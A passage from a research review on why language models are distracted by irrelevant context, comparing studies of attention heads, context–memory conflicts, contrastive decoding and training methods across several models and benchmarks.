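Gao and colleagues' filtering experiment seems to contradict Liu, because removing random passages helped even though the amount of hard text stayed the same. Model size can't explain this, since Gao's models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and should have performed better than Liu's.

The kind of filler could explain part of the loss. Random Wikipedia passages contain names and dates that might be mistaken for an answer, unlike Liu's random numbers and repeated sentences. But Llama-3.1-8B also did worse in longer contexts when the number of hard passages stayed the same and the rest was a single filler text, repeated.

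The wording of the task probably matters more. Liu's prompt ends with the exact words that precede the code, so the evidence should get a much higher attention score than the filler. Natural questions don't repeat the text around the evidence in this way. Suppose the filler is 3,200 times as long as the evidence. If the evidence scores 10 points above the filler, the softmax formula gives the evidence 0.87 of the attention, but if it scores 7 points above, it gets only 0.26. With Liu's threshold of 0.35, the filler would cause a loss only in the second case. A smaller score gap would also explain why Chroma's models declined faster when the evidence resembled the question less.

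Hard passages would have a similar effect. Once they have reduced attention to the evidence close to the threshold, the attention that random passages take could be enough to change the answer. In Liu's neutral contexts, the evidence received more attention than it needed.

This can't explain Llama's losses with repeated filler, because the evidence's predicted share of attention was almost the same in the shorter and longer contexts. Those losses appeared between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, beyond the range that Liu tested, so length itself may reduce accuracy there. Liu's attention measure needs only one pass through a model with public weights, so researchers could apply it to those contexts and check whether accuracy falls while the evidence keeps its share.

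## The attention heads that carry irrelevant text into the answer

Liu's experiment did not show whether low attention on the evidence causes wrong answers or only accompanies them. Testing this requires changing something inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intrusion Pathway* with five decoder-only models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL. They trace part of the harm from irrelevant text to a small group of attention heads, most of which are not the heads that find useful evidence.

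### One question after six different texts

Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They put different texts before it and measured how much the logit of "Berlin" changed. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 2.3 in this logit divides the odds of "Berlin" by about ten.

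| Text before the question | Kind of text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Evidence | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Hard distractor | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | Random word | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | Neutral filler | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Neutral filler | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Context–memory conflict | −2.6 |

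By this measure, a sentence about computers did nearly as much damage as a false statement about the German capital, and the sentence about Paris helped. But whether a model answers correctly also depends on the scores of competing answers. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models give a higher score to any word that has already appeared in the context, even a single random one. They call this contextual entrainment. In their test on capital cities, a distracting sentence raised the correct city's logit in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.5 to 20.7 and the distracting city's from 8.8 to 13.0, so the correct city's lead shrank.

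The average effects over all questions are also smaller than in the example. A short unrelated sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models and raised it by 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen. A Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five. In Llama, the short sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45, but its lead over the best wrong answer shrank by only 0.28.

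### How the sentence reaches the end of the prompt

The word "Computers" can affect the answer only if some mechanism carries its influence to the last position in the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues looked for that mechanism in three steps.

In each layer, after the attention heads have mixed information between tokens, a small network transforms each token's vector separately. At "Germany", this network adds information associated with the country. The unrelated sentence barely changed that information, so the model had not lost its knowledge of Germany. But the network also adds associated information at "Computers", so later layers receive the irrelevant word's associations too.

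Some heads then copy words from the sentence to the last position. In an experiment to confirm this, swapping one word's value vector for another's while holding the attention weights fixed moved the heads' output towards the new word.

Other heads, in the middle layers, select a suitable answer from the context. They gave 0.19 to 0.27 of their attention to a correct answer in a matching sentence and only about 0.01 to unrelated filler. The score of "Berlin" still fell, even though the knowledge was intact and these heads gave the filler so little attention.

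### Blocking what heads read and restoring what they write

The next two interventions act on all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers, but only at the last position. In the first, Kukreja and colleagues kept the unrelated text in the prompt but replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run on the question alone. In the second, they blocked the heads' attention to the unrelated text.

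Blocking raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17 in any model. Replacing the outputs did far more. The table shows how much of the change from a 100-token paragraph it reversed, and how much of the benefit it removed when the added text was useful evidence instead:

| Model | Change in logit from the paragraph | Share reversed | Benefit of evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.88 | 54% | 68% |
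| Mistral-7B | −1.57 | 60% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.48 | −6% | 33% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −1.23 | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | −1.72 | 53% | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives ranges of 41–90% for the loss reversed, with short and long texts together, and 45–87% for the benefit removed. Both leave out Qwen.)

In Llama, the replacement had an effect of about 1.0 logit. The two interventions have different effects because a head's output depends on its attention to the words of the question as well as to the unrelated text, and in earlier layers those words have already attended to the sentence about computers. By the middle layers, the vectors for "Germany" and "capital" may differ slightly from those in the bare question, and blocking attention from the last position to the unrelated sentence doesn't reverse that change.

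This counts against Shaier and colleagues' suggestion that distractible models are "attentive to everything in the context". If a model went wrong because its last position attended to every word, blocking its attention to the useless ones should have repaired most of the damage. The same result is also a problem for the rival claim about attention to the evidence, because Gao and colleagues and Liu both measured attention at the last position, where this indirect influence doesn't show up.

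However, the comparison has two limits. Question words could still attend to the unrelated text, so attention may have caused the harm by another route. The replacement outputs also come from a run in which the model was already working out the answer "Berlin", so inserting them should help wherever the damage occurred. A recovery therefore shows where the answer can be repaired, which may not be where it was damaged. The results across layers fit this. Replacing the outputs of both the heads and the small networks in the early third of Llama's layers recovered 1% of the loss, compared with 60% for the middle third and 88% for the last.

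### How to score an intrusion head

To find a narrower target, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head separately:

intrusion score = average over prompts of *a* · max(0, *c*₀ − *c*₁)

Here *a* is the head's total attention from the last position to the unrelated text, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the head's direct contributions to the correct answer's logit without and with that text. Suppose a head contributes 0.9 to "Berlin" in the bare question. When the sentence about computers is added, the head gives that sentence 0.4 of its attention and its contribution to "Berlin" falls to 0.4. Its score is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.2. A head that attends to the sentence just as much scores 0 if its contribution to "Berlin" doesn't change.

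The highest-scoring heads are the intrusion heads. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the layers. Their attention to irrelevant text is expected, because the score rewards it. When each head's output was split into the part from the unrelated text and the part from everything else, the first part promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The heads supported "Berlin" less because the second part, which comes mainly from the question, became weaker.

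Softmax explains some of this, because attention weights sum to one and attention to the new sentence therefore reduces attention elsewhere. In Llama, though, nearly all of that attention came from the special token at the start of the prompt, which carries little information about the question. The weaker support for "Berlin" in Llama came mostly from the last position's own vector, which earlier layers had changed.

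Blocking an intrusion head's attention to the unrelated text removes that text's contribution to the head's output. It also multiplies the rest of the output by 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the unrelated text's original share of the attention, because the remaining weights must again add up to 1. If the unrelated text had a quarter of the attention, the rest of the output grows by a third.

### Separate from the heads that find evidence?

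If a single trait made models attentive to everything, the same heads should carry both distractors and evidence to the answer. Kukreja and colleagues therefore also ranked heads by how strongly they retrieve an answer from useful evidence. Depending on the model, three to six heads were in the top 20 for both intrusion and retrieval. Most top intrusion heads are not top retrieval heads, but the overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

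They then removed the shared heads from both lists and blocked each remaining group's attention to the added text. These are the changes in the correct answer's logit:

| Model | Evidence, intrusion heads blocked | Evidence, retrieval heads blocked | Unrelated paragraph, intrusion heads blocked | Unrelated paragraph, retrieval heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | −0.49 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
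| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.03 | −0.30 | +0.37 | +0.09 |

In Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL, the retrieval heads and intrusion heads play different roles. Blocking the retrieval heads from attending to the evidence removes much of its benefit, while blocking the intrusion heads removes little of it and reduces the harm from the unrelated paragraph. A model could therefore be good at both using evidence and ignoring irrelevant text, which would not be possible if both depended on a single trait. This separation does not hold in Pythia, where the intrusion heads mattered more for using evidence, or in Qwen, where blocking them hurt performance with both the evidence and the unrelated paragraph.

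The heads with both roles also seem to cause a good deal of the interference. Blocking Llama's full top 20 heads after a short unrelated sentence raised the correct answer's logit by 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a set of 20 that excluded strong retrieval heads. Even if the two groups of heads are separate, their strengths could still be correlated across models, since a training method that strengthens one group might also strengthen the other.

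### Are these the heads that repeat words from the context?

Niu and colleagues had already looked for the heads behind contextual entrainment. They trained an on–off switch for every head in Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for each head turned off. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads. Turning these off lowered the distracting city's average rank among possible next words from about 38 to about 1,290. The correct city's average rank stayed at 1, so turning off the heads didn't change the answer.

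None of the 36 entrainment heads is among Llama's top 20 intrusion heads. Kukreja and colleagues take this as evidence that the two groups are distinct, but they also calculate that a random set of heads would share only 0.7 with the top 20 on average, so about half of such sets would share none. The intrusion score also makes overlap less likely, because it counts a head's *direct* contribution to the answer, which favours late layers, and only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads are in the last third of the layers.

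For anyone who wants to use such heads, it matters more whether they are the same from task to task. Niu and colleagues found between 30 and 110 heads for each of 15 kinds of fact and concluded that the heads are specific to the kind. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in the same model with 19 kinds, using prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They then switched off 80 heads and measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead over the distractor came back. Switching off heads found in a search on the same kind of fact restored 1.40 times the loss, and switching off a single set shared by all 19 kinds restored 1.46 times. Separate searches can evidently pick different heads from a pool that the kinds of fact largely share.

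A value above 1 means the correct answer ended up further ahead than it was without any distractor, so these heads must affect more than the distraction. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether heads affect one task in particular. Switching off five heads selected for a copying task had an average effect of 0.41 nats on that task, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But when the researchers subtracted the selected heads' effect on arithmetic, the remaining 0.14 was within the range for random heads, so the evidence that the selected heads mattered especially for copying was weak.

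### Recovering lost accuracy on four tasks

Kukreja and colleagues fixed a set of about ten intrusion heads per model, excluding strong retrieval heads, and tested it on longer problems. GSM-DC and GSM-IC are maths problems with irrelevant quantities or an irrelevant sentence added. The HotpotQA questions included up to eight extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and the medical research questions in PubMedQA included up to four extra abstracts. When the researchers ranked the heads again on each task, nine or ten of the top ten were the same as before in all four models.

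The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered:

| Intervention | GSM-DC | GSM-IC | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state replaced | 96.7% | 108.8% | 85.5% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Ten heads blocked | 57.3% | 58.5% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Twenty heads blocked | 28.8% | 27.8% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% |

In the first intervention, they replaced the whole vector at the last position with the one from a run without distractors, at every word the model wrote. This requires a clean version of the prompt, and anyone who had one would simply use it. The high recovery is also less surprising than it looks. In Llama, the replacement took place just before the last two of 32 layers, when the clean run had nearly settled on its next word. (That can't explain the 108.8% on GSM-IC, where the models did better than without the distractor,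 but this figure comes from only two models.)

Blocking ten heads does not require a clean run without the irrelevant text. Blocking the set of twenty, which includes heads that also retrieve evidence, recovered about half as much as blocking the ten. This supports the view that retrieving evidence and carrying irrelevant text into the answer are partly separate functions.

The 57% average is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 45.3% for PubMedQA when comparing all three interventions on the same cases, which lowers the average to 52%. On HotpotQA, blocking the heads changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points with four extra paragraphs but added 20 to 34 points with eight. With its heads blocked, Llama scored higher with six extra paragraphs (56%) than with four (44%). More distracting text shouldn't help, so chance probably plays a large part. Without blocking, all the accuracies on HotpotQA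 and PubMedQA are multiples of two points, as they would be with 50 questions. Several of the accuracies with blocking are not, so the two sets of results may come from different samples. The published results for these tasks also don't include a test with ten random heads.

It's also unclear why the same kind of block had so little effect on the simple questions used to find the heads. In Llama, blocking ten heads raised the correct answer's logit by 0.009 when the irrelevant text was a short sentence and by 0.015 when it was a paragraph, less than 1% of the drop the text had caused. Perhaps the heads matter more when the distractors resemble the evidence, as they do in HotpotQA.

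### Heads that give the evidence too little attention

Other researchers think the problem is that models neglect the relevant text. Using contexts with the relevant and irrelevant parts labeled, they scored each head by how much attention it gave to the relevant part while the model wrote its answer, and called the highest-scoring ones contextual heads. Performance improved when they raised these heads' attention to the relevant text and fell when they lowered it. The same changes in other heads had very little effect. They propose shifting the contextual heads' activations so that relevant text gets more attention.

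Because this result is causal, it supports the claim about attention on the evidence more directly than Liu's correlation does. Both it and the work on intrusion heads show that a small group of heads has an outsized influence on distraction. The remedy here strengthens attention to useful text in heads that already specialise in it, while the intrusion-head remedy restricts attention to irrelevant text in heads that mostly don't specialise in useful text.

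The two remedies overlap more than this suggests. A head that gives more attention to the evidence gives less to everything else, so a gain could come from either change. Kukreja and colleagues were able to separate them in their intrusion heads. After an unrelated paragraph, they removed the part of the output that came from it, strengthened the rest, or did both. The table shows the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

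| Model | Unrelated part removed | Rest strengthened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

In Mistral and Qwen, removing the unrelated text's contribution made the correct answer less likely, and only strengthening the contribution of the remaining text helped, as we would expect if the models paid too little attention to useful text. In Pythia, most of the improvement came from the removal, as we would expect if the unrelated text itself did harm. Neither explanation fits all five models, and most of these effects are very small.

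### Attention in the right place and a wrong answer

More attention to the evidence can help only if the model isn't already attending to it. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, using a memory task from psychology. The model reads 24 letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *N* places back, which is the evidence. A "lure" instead matches a letter at the wrong distance, and it works like a hard distractor. With *N* = 2, the models typically reported a match for 79% of lures whose matching letter was one place away from the right position, against 4% of other non-matching letters.

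When models missed a true match, the heads that matter most for the task had usually attended to the right place. They attended elsewhere in only 16% of the misses for *N* = 2 and in 7–8% for *N* = 3 and 4. In roughly half of the misses, the heads attended to the right place but their combined output favored the wrong answer. In most of the remaining misses, their output favored the right answer, but later layers did not preserve it.

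Gong then compared two remedies by their effect on d′, which measures how far apart a model's scores for matches and non-matches are, in standard deviations. Across *N* = 2 to 4, sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters were at the other positions raised it by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *N*. At *N* = 4, where the initial median d′ was 0.91, the median gain from this removal was 0.44. Removing the same amount of random information had no effect.

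Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in Llama and accuracy fell, perhaps because they changed every head. Gong's result suggests that changing only the relevant heads avoids the harm but brings little benefit. If a head already gives 90% of its attention to the right letter, sharpening can remove only the 10% that goes to the other letters, and many other heads still add information about those letters.

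This fits the finding that blocking the middle layers from attending to unrelated text repairs little. In both cases, the distracting content had spread through the model by routes that a measurement of attention in a few heads would miss. But the experiment doesn't clearly refute the claim about attention on the evidence. Gong counted a head as on target if the right position got at least as much attention as each of its two neighbours, so a head could qualify with a fairly small share of its attention there. For false alarms on lures, the heads attended more to a neighbouring position than to the right one in over 90% of cases. A head that attends to matching letters would do this, but so would one that attends to the wrong position regardless of the letter. A simple classifier could tell lures from true matches almost perfectly using the model's internal vectors, so the model had the necessary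 information but made little use of it.

### From one sentence to a long context

None of these interventions was tested on contexts close to 128,000 tokens long. Kukreja and colleagues varied the unrelated text from 1 to 300 tokens and found that the damage levelled off at about 50. This levelling-off seems to occur only with unrelated text. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy kept falling as paragraphs were added, from 68% with no extra paragraphs to 44% with four and 18% with eight. Gao and colleagues found that extra filler still lowered accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the levelling-off may not last even for unrelated text.

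The tasks also differ. The question about Germany has no evidence in its context, and the model answers from memory. It never has to find one passage among a thousand, which is when the relevant passage is most likely to get too little attention. If other models have a threshold like the one in Liu's results, attention to the evidence may stay above that threshold in short prompts. Attention would then look unimportant in short-prompt experiments, which are the easiest to run.

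Blocking intrusion heads would also be cruder in a long context. If irrelevant text has nine tenths of a head's attention, blocking that text multiplies the rest of the head's output by ten. Someone would also have to mark the irrelevant passages first, because blocking useful evidence along with them can do harm. When the researchers gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen prompts with both useful evidence and an unrelated text, and blocked 20 intrusion heads from attending to either one, the correct answer became less likely in all three models.

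## Whether attending to more of the context helps with contradictions

If Shaier and colleagues' explanation is right, attending to everything in the context should also have a benefit, because the model should more readily accept text that contradicts its memory. If the same trait causes both this and distractibility, anything that makes a model follow contradictory text more readily would also make it easier to distract. Researchers have tried several ways to strengthen the context's influence, and a few tested the same models on both conflicting and irrelevant text.

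### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for the attention heads responsible for conflicts between a model's context and its memory. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for France's capital. They used only countries whose capital the model could already name correctly. In the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they found memory heads, which push the model towards answering Paris, and context heads, which push it towards Rome.

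To score a head, they ran the model on the same prompt with a placeholder instead of "Rome" and recorded the head's output. They then put that output into the run on the original prompt, kept all the other heads fixed, and measured how the balance between the two answers changed. They could steer the model toward either answer by removing the heads that favoured the other. Averaged over eight models, this raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

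Another of their experiments shows why a model's context share does little to predict its answer. In cases where GPT-2 XL answered Paris, blocking the last position's attention to "Rome" made Paris more likely, as expected. But blocking its attention to "France" in the same false sentence made Paris less likely. The vector for "France" contains information the model learned about the country in training, so attention to the context can also strengthen the answer from memory.

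Later work suggests that the two groups of heads are less distinct than they seemed. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the same component can contribute to both the context's answer and the remembered one, which limits what removing it can achieve.

Jin and colleagues also tested their method on 1,000 Natural Questions items, each with the top five passages from a search, at least one of them relevant. Removing heads that worked against the context improved recall, which measures whether the response contains the correct answer, by an average of 6.2%. Many of these passages were probably distractors, so giving the context more influence didn't make the models worse overall, even when some of it was unhelpful. Without a test on the relevant passages alone, we can't tell whether the distractors did more harm than before.

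### How certainty and instructions change the outcome

More recent models usually accept a statement that contradicts what they learned in training, unless the prompt discourages it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five of them on 450 PopQA questions. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The study used the subject's Wikipedia page views as a measure of how certain the model should be, with 150 questions each about obscure, moderately known and famous subjects.

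In one condition, the model saw only the document and the question. In another, it first answered without the document, then received a message that a new source disagreed, followed by the document and the question again. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the document's answer:

| Model | Document only, obscure | Document only, famous | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous |
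|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

After first giving its own answer, Llama followed the document in 84.6% of cases on obscure subjects and 53.8% on famous ones. The paper's discussion lists 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects, but that is its rate for obscure ones. Page views are only a rough measure of certainty. Without a document, the models answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they abandoned were wrong anyway.

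Instructions had a larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all five models followed the document 100% of the time. With the second, the reported rates range from 6.1% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for DeepSeek. These rates leave out responses that gave neither answer, which were common. Judging from the paper's breakdown by certainty, GPT-5.5 and Claude each followed the document in 5 of their 100 responses, Gemini in 6, Llama in 41 and DeepSeek in 63.

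Following the context doesn't seem to be a fixed trait, because Llama and DeepSeek changed order between conditions. DeepSeek followed the document more often than Llama when the models saw only the document and when they were supposed to use their own knowledge, but less often after they had committed to an answer. Part of that drop comes from hedging, since about a quarter of DeepSeek's responses in that condition gave neither answer. The study didn't measure attention, and an instruction can change a model's attention weights as well as its answer. But broad attention could explain the results only if its breadth varied with the prompt.

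Following the context is also the wrong response in some tasks. *Task Matters* uses the same conflicts in tasks with different rules and scores each response by the rule for that task. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with one that implausibly contradicted it, and 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted it. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it lost about 31 points if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2 therefore followed the context too much in the first task and too little in the second, so strengthening the context's influence in both would improve the second result but worsen the first.

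That cost may depend on how the context gains influence. In *Task Matters*, adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's belief helped on context-only tasks and hurt on memory-only ones. Repeating the passage until it was about as long also helped on context-only tasks, but without distracting the models much on memory-only ones. (The abstract describes both strategies as harmful when the model should use its memory, which is stronger than the paper's analysis of repetition.)

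### Irrelevant text between the contradiction and the question

Neutral filler can make a model either more or less likely to follow a contradiction. *Memory vs. Context?* tests this with false statements about capital cities, placing a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question. With 128 tokens of filler, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital in 93% of cases, up from 29%. The effect was inconsistent in other model families. The false answer became more common in a few models, by up to 22.8 percentage points, but less common in others, by as much as 28.2 points in Qwen3 and 38.8 points in Ministral-3.

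If only the false statement's share of attention mattered, the filler should make false answers less common. This happens in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models but not in Pythia-2.8B. Perhaps the filler makes the prompt more like a reading test, where the answer normally comes from the text. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim did make the claim more persuasive in all 31 models.

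In Pythia, true statements about other countries' capitals made false answers less common at nearly every model size, the opposite of the filler's effect. These statements are hard distractors, so they may have taken more attention from the false statement than the plant-cell filler did. But a list of true capitals could also prompt the model to continue with another true one.

### Amplifying the context while the model writes

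Context-aware decoding is a way to strengthen the context without retraining the model. At each step, the program computes the probability of every possible next token twice, once without the context (*p*₁) and once with it (*p*₂). It then picks the token with the highest

log p₂ + α (log p₂ − log p₁)

where α sets the strength of the amplification. With α = 1, this amounts to comparing p₂² / p₁.

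Suppose a model reads the altered Tesla paragraph, with Vienna in place of Prague. It gives Prague a probability of 0.60 and Vienna 0.10 without the paragraph, and Prague 0.50 and Vienna 0.40 with it. Ordinary decoding picks Prague, but Vienna has the higher amplified score, 1.60 to Prague's 0.42.

The method can also create errors when there is no conflict. Suppose the model reads the original paragraph, which raises the probability of Prague from 0.90 to 0.95 and that of Gospić, the town Tesla left, from 0.001 to 0.04. The scores are then about 1.00 for Prague and 1.60 for Gospić, so the method picks the wrong answer even though the model gave the right one a much higher probability. This happens because the score depends heavily on the relative increase in probability, which can't be large for an answer that was already likely.

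Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, measured both effects. They divided question sets according to whether the model's own knowledge agreed with the context. Their conflicting group consists of questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so it is closer to unknown knowledge than to a set of deliberate contradictions. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

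| Model | Conflict, ordinary | Conflict, amplified | No conflict, ordinary | No conflict, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 38.5 | 40.5 | 73.1 | 67.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 19.8 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| FLAN-T5-3B | 45.2 | 39.3 | 52.2 | 35.7 |

Only LLaMA2 showed the expected trade-off, improving when there was a conflict and getting worse when there wasn't. OPT improved in both cases, and FLAN-T5 got worse in both. LLaMA2 also improved from 61.7 to 68.8 on a set of contexts with deliberately replaced answers.

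Yuan and colleagues' own method decides token by token whether to amplify. It compares how surprising each possible token is given the context with the model's uncertainty without the context, and treats tokens outside a set range as signs of a conflict. With α = 1, the setting they used, the formula for the remaining tokens reduces to log *p*₂, which is ordinary decoding. LLaMA2 then scored 39.9 under conflict and 72.4 without conflict, keeping most of the gain and losing less than a point. The trade-off therefore comes largely from amplifying everything, whether or not there is a conflict.

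### Whether amplification makes models easier to distract

Yuan and colleagues also tested passages from a real search system, and this result looks the most like the predicted trade-off. Context-aware decoding scored 16.2, compared with 16.8 for ordinary decoding. With a perfect filter that removed all the noise from the passages, the scores were 34.1 and 34.9. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall on the unfiltered passages to noise, but the gap was no larger there than on the filtered ones.

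The test could hardly have detected greater distractibility anyway. Each question came with one passage, and the researchers used only questions the model couldn't answer from memory. If the passage didn't contain the answer, the model was almost certain to fail under either method, so a distractor could rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A better test would pair irrelevant passages with questions the model can answer from memory, or combine the evidence with several distractors.

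### Training a model to follow relevant text and ignore the rest

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, did test both abilities properly, and found that one training method improved both. They wanted models to put relevant context first, their own memory second and irrelevant context last. Their training data contained four kinds of examples:

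- a relevant passage, with the correct answer as the target
- a relevant passage in which another answer replaced the correct one, with the replacement as the target
- an irrelevant passage, with the answer the model gave before this training as the target
- no passage, with the same target as for an irrelevant one

The model also had to state whether its answer came from the context. One test question was about which band Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters played in, and the altered passage named the Rolling Stones. The trained model answered the Rolling Stones, while the other models in the comparison still answered Pink Floyd.

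Li and colleagues tested whether models followed a contradiction by using altered passages for questions that all five of their original models could answer from memory. They tested resistance to hard distractors with SQuAD 2.0 questions whose passages are on topic but don't contain the answer. A model passed the distractor test if fewer than half of the words in its response came from the passage. This measures only whether the model copied from the distractor, so a wrong answer from memory also passes.

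They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the target is always the correct answer even when the passage doesn't support it. With their method, PaLM 540B, the largest model, followed contradictions 24 times as well and resisted distractors 6 times as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. These multiples are so large because the ordinarily fine-tuned model did badly. It can have followed at most about 4% of the contradictions and resisted at most about 17% of the distractors. The model trained with their method resisted distractors 1.6 times as well as the original model did before any fine-tuning.

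The scores for following contradictions and resisting distractors rose together, which a fixed trade-off would not allow. They also responded to different parts of the training data. Reducing or removing the altered passages made T5 XXL much worse at following contradictions, while reducing the irrelevant passages made it much worse at resisting distractors. Adding the altered passages slightly lowered resistance to distractors, but this drop was small compared with the gains.

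Models could also learn to follow contradictions without ever seeing one in training. The table shows how often two models followed an altered passage after training without any altered examples:

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| Passages count as relevant if they contain the answer | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
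| Stricter check, without TriviaQA, the noisiest dataset | 52% | 69% |

An ordinary training example with an unhelpful passage rewards the model for giving an answer that the passage doesn't support. This teaches the model to disregard what it reads, including passages that contain the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the models much easier to distract. The same kind of training data therefore made them worse at both using helpful passages and ignoring distractors, whereas a trade-off would have improved one ability as the other weakened.

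The study shows that training can produce both abilities in one model, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated in models without such training. Its tests presented relevant and irrelevant passages separately, so they don't show whether the model could follow an altered passage surrounded by distractors. Li and colleagues also didn't measure attention, and a model could learn to judge whether a passage is relevant and choose its answer accordingly without changing how much it attends to the passage.

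T5 and PaLM are several generations old. The nearest comparison among newer models is Jeripity Venkata's instruction test, where GPT-5.5 and Claude followed a false document every time they were supposed to and almost never when they weren't. Each model could do both without retraining. However, ignoring a false answer to the question is a different skill from ignoring a hard distractor.

### Two passages that disagree

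When two passages contradict each other, giving the whole context more influence doesn't favour either one, but the model's memory often does. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the correct capital, then one with a false capital, then the question. The model chose the capital it remembered 97.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% when only the false sentence was present. It also reached the answer differently, by copying the capital from the first sentence instead of drawing on what it had learned about the country. The preference could be partly due to position, since Jin and colleagues report only one order of the sentences.

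This complicates comparing conflicts between the context and a model's memory with conflicts between two passages. A model that relies on its memory appears to resist the context when the only answer there contradicts that memory, but appears to attend to the context when one of two conflicting passages matches it. If the memory is wrong or out of date, the model will choose the wrong passage.

*Task Matters* also includes a test in which one passage agrees with the model's memory and another contradicts it. To score well, the model has to acknowledge that both answers are possible instead of picking one. When the contradiction was plausible, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 59.7, about the same as the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B at 60.2. When it was implausible, they scored 66.6 and 67.1, respectively. The scores aren't strictly comparable because each model was tested on a separate set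 of conflicts based on its own memory, but the task is evidently not easy for newer models.

### Finding the sentences behind a contradiction

Other tasks ask the model to find the contradiction itself. In Sileo (2026), in *Logic Haystacks*, a model reads up to 2,048 short statements, about 25,000 tokens, and a hypothesis that conflicts with some of them. It has to name the statements responsible. One example has three statements:

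- L0: Everyone who is happy is rich.
- L1: Mary is happy.
- L2: Nina is rich.

The hypothesis is that Mary is not rich. L0 and L1 contradict it only when combined, and L2 is a hard distractor.

Sileo used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to remove any statements that contradicted each other. He also used it to check that every statement in the answer was necessary, by removing each in turn and testing whether the contradiction disappeared. Shorter versions of a text keep the same evidence and drop some of the distractors at random, so a lower score on the longer version can't be due to a harder proof.

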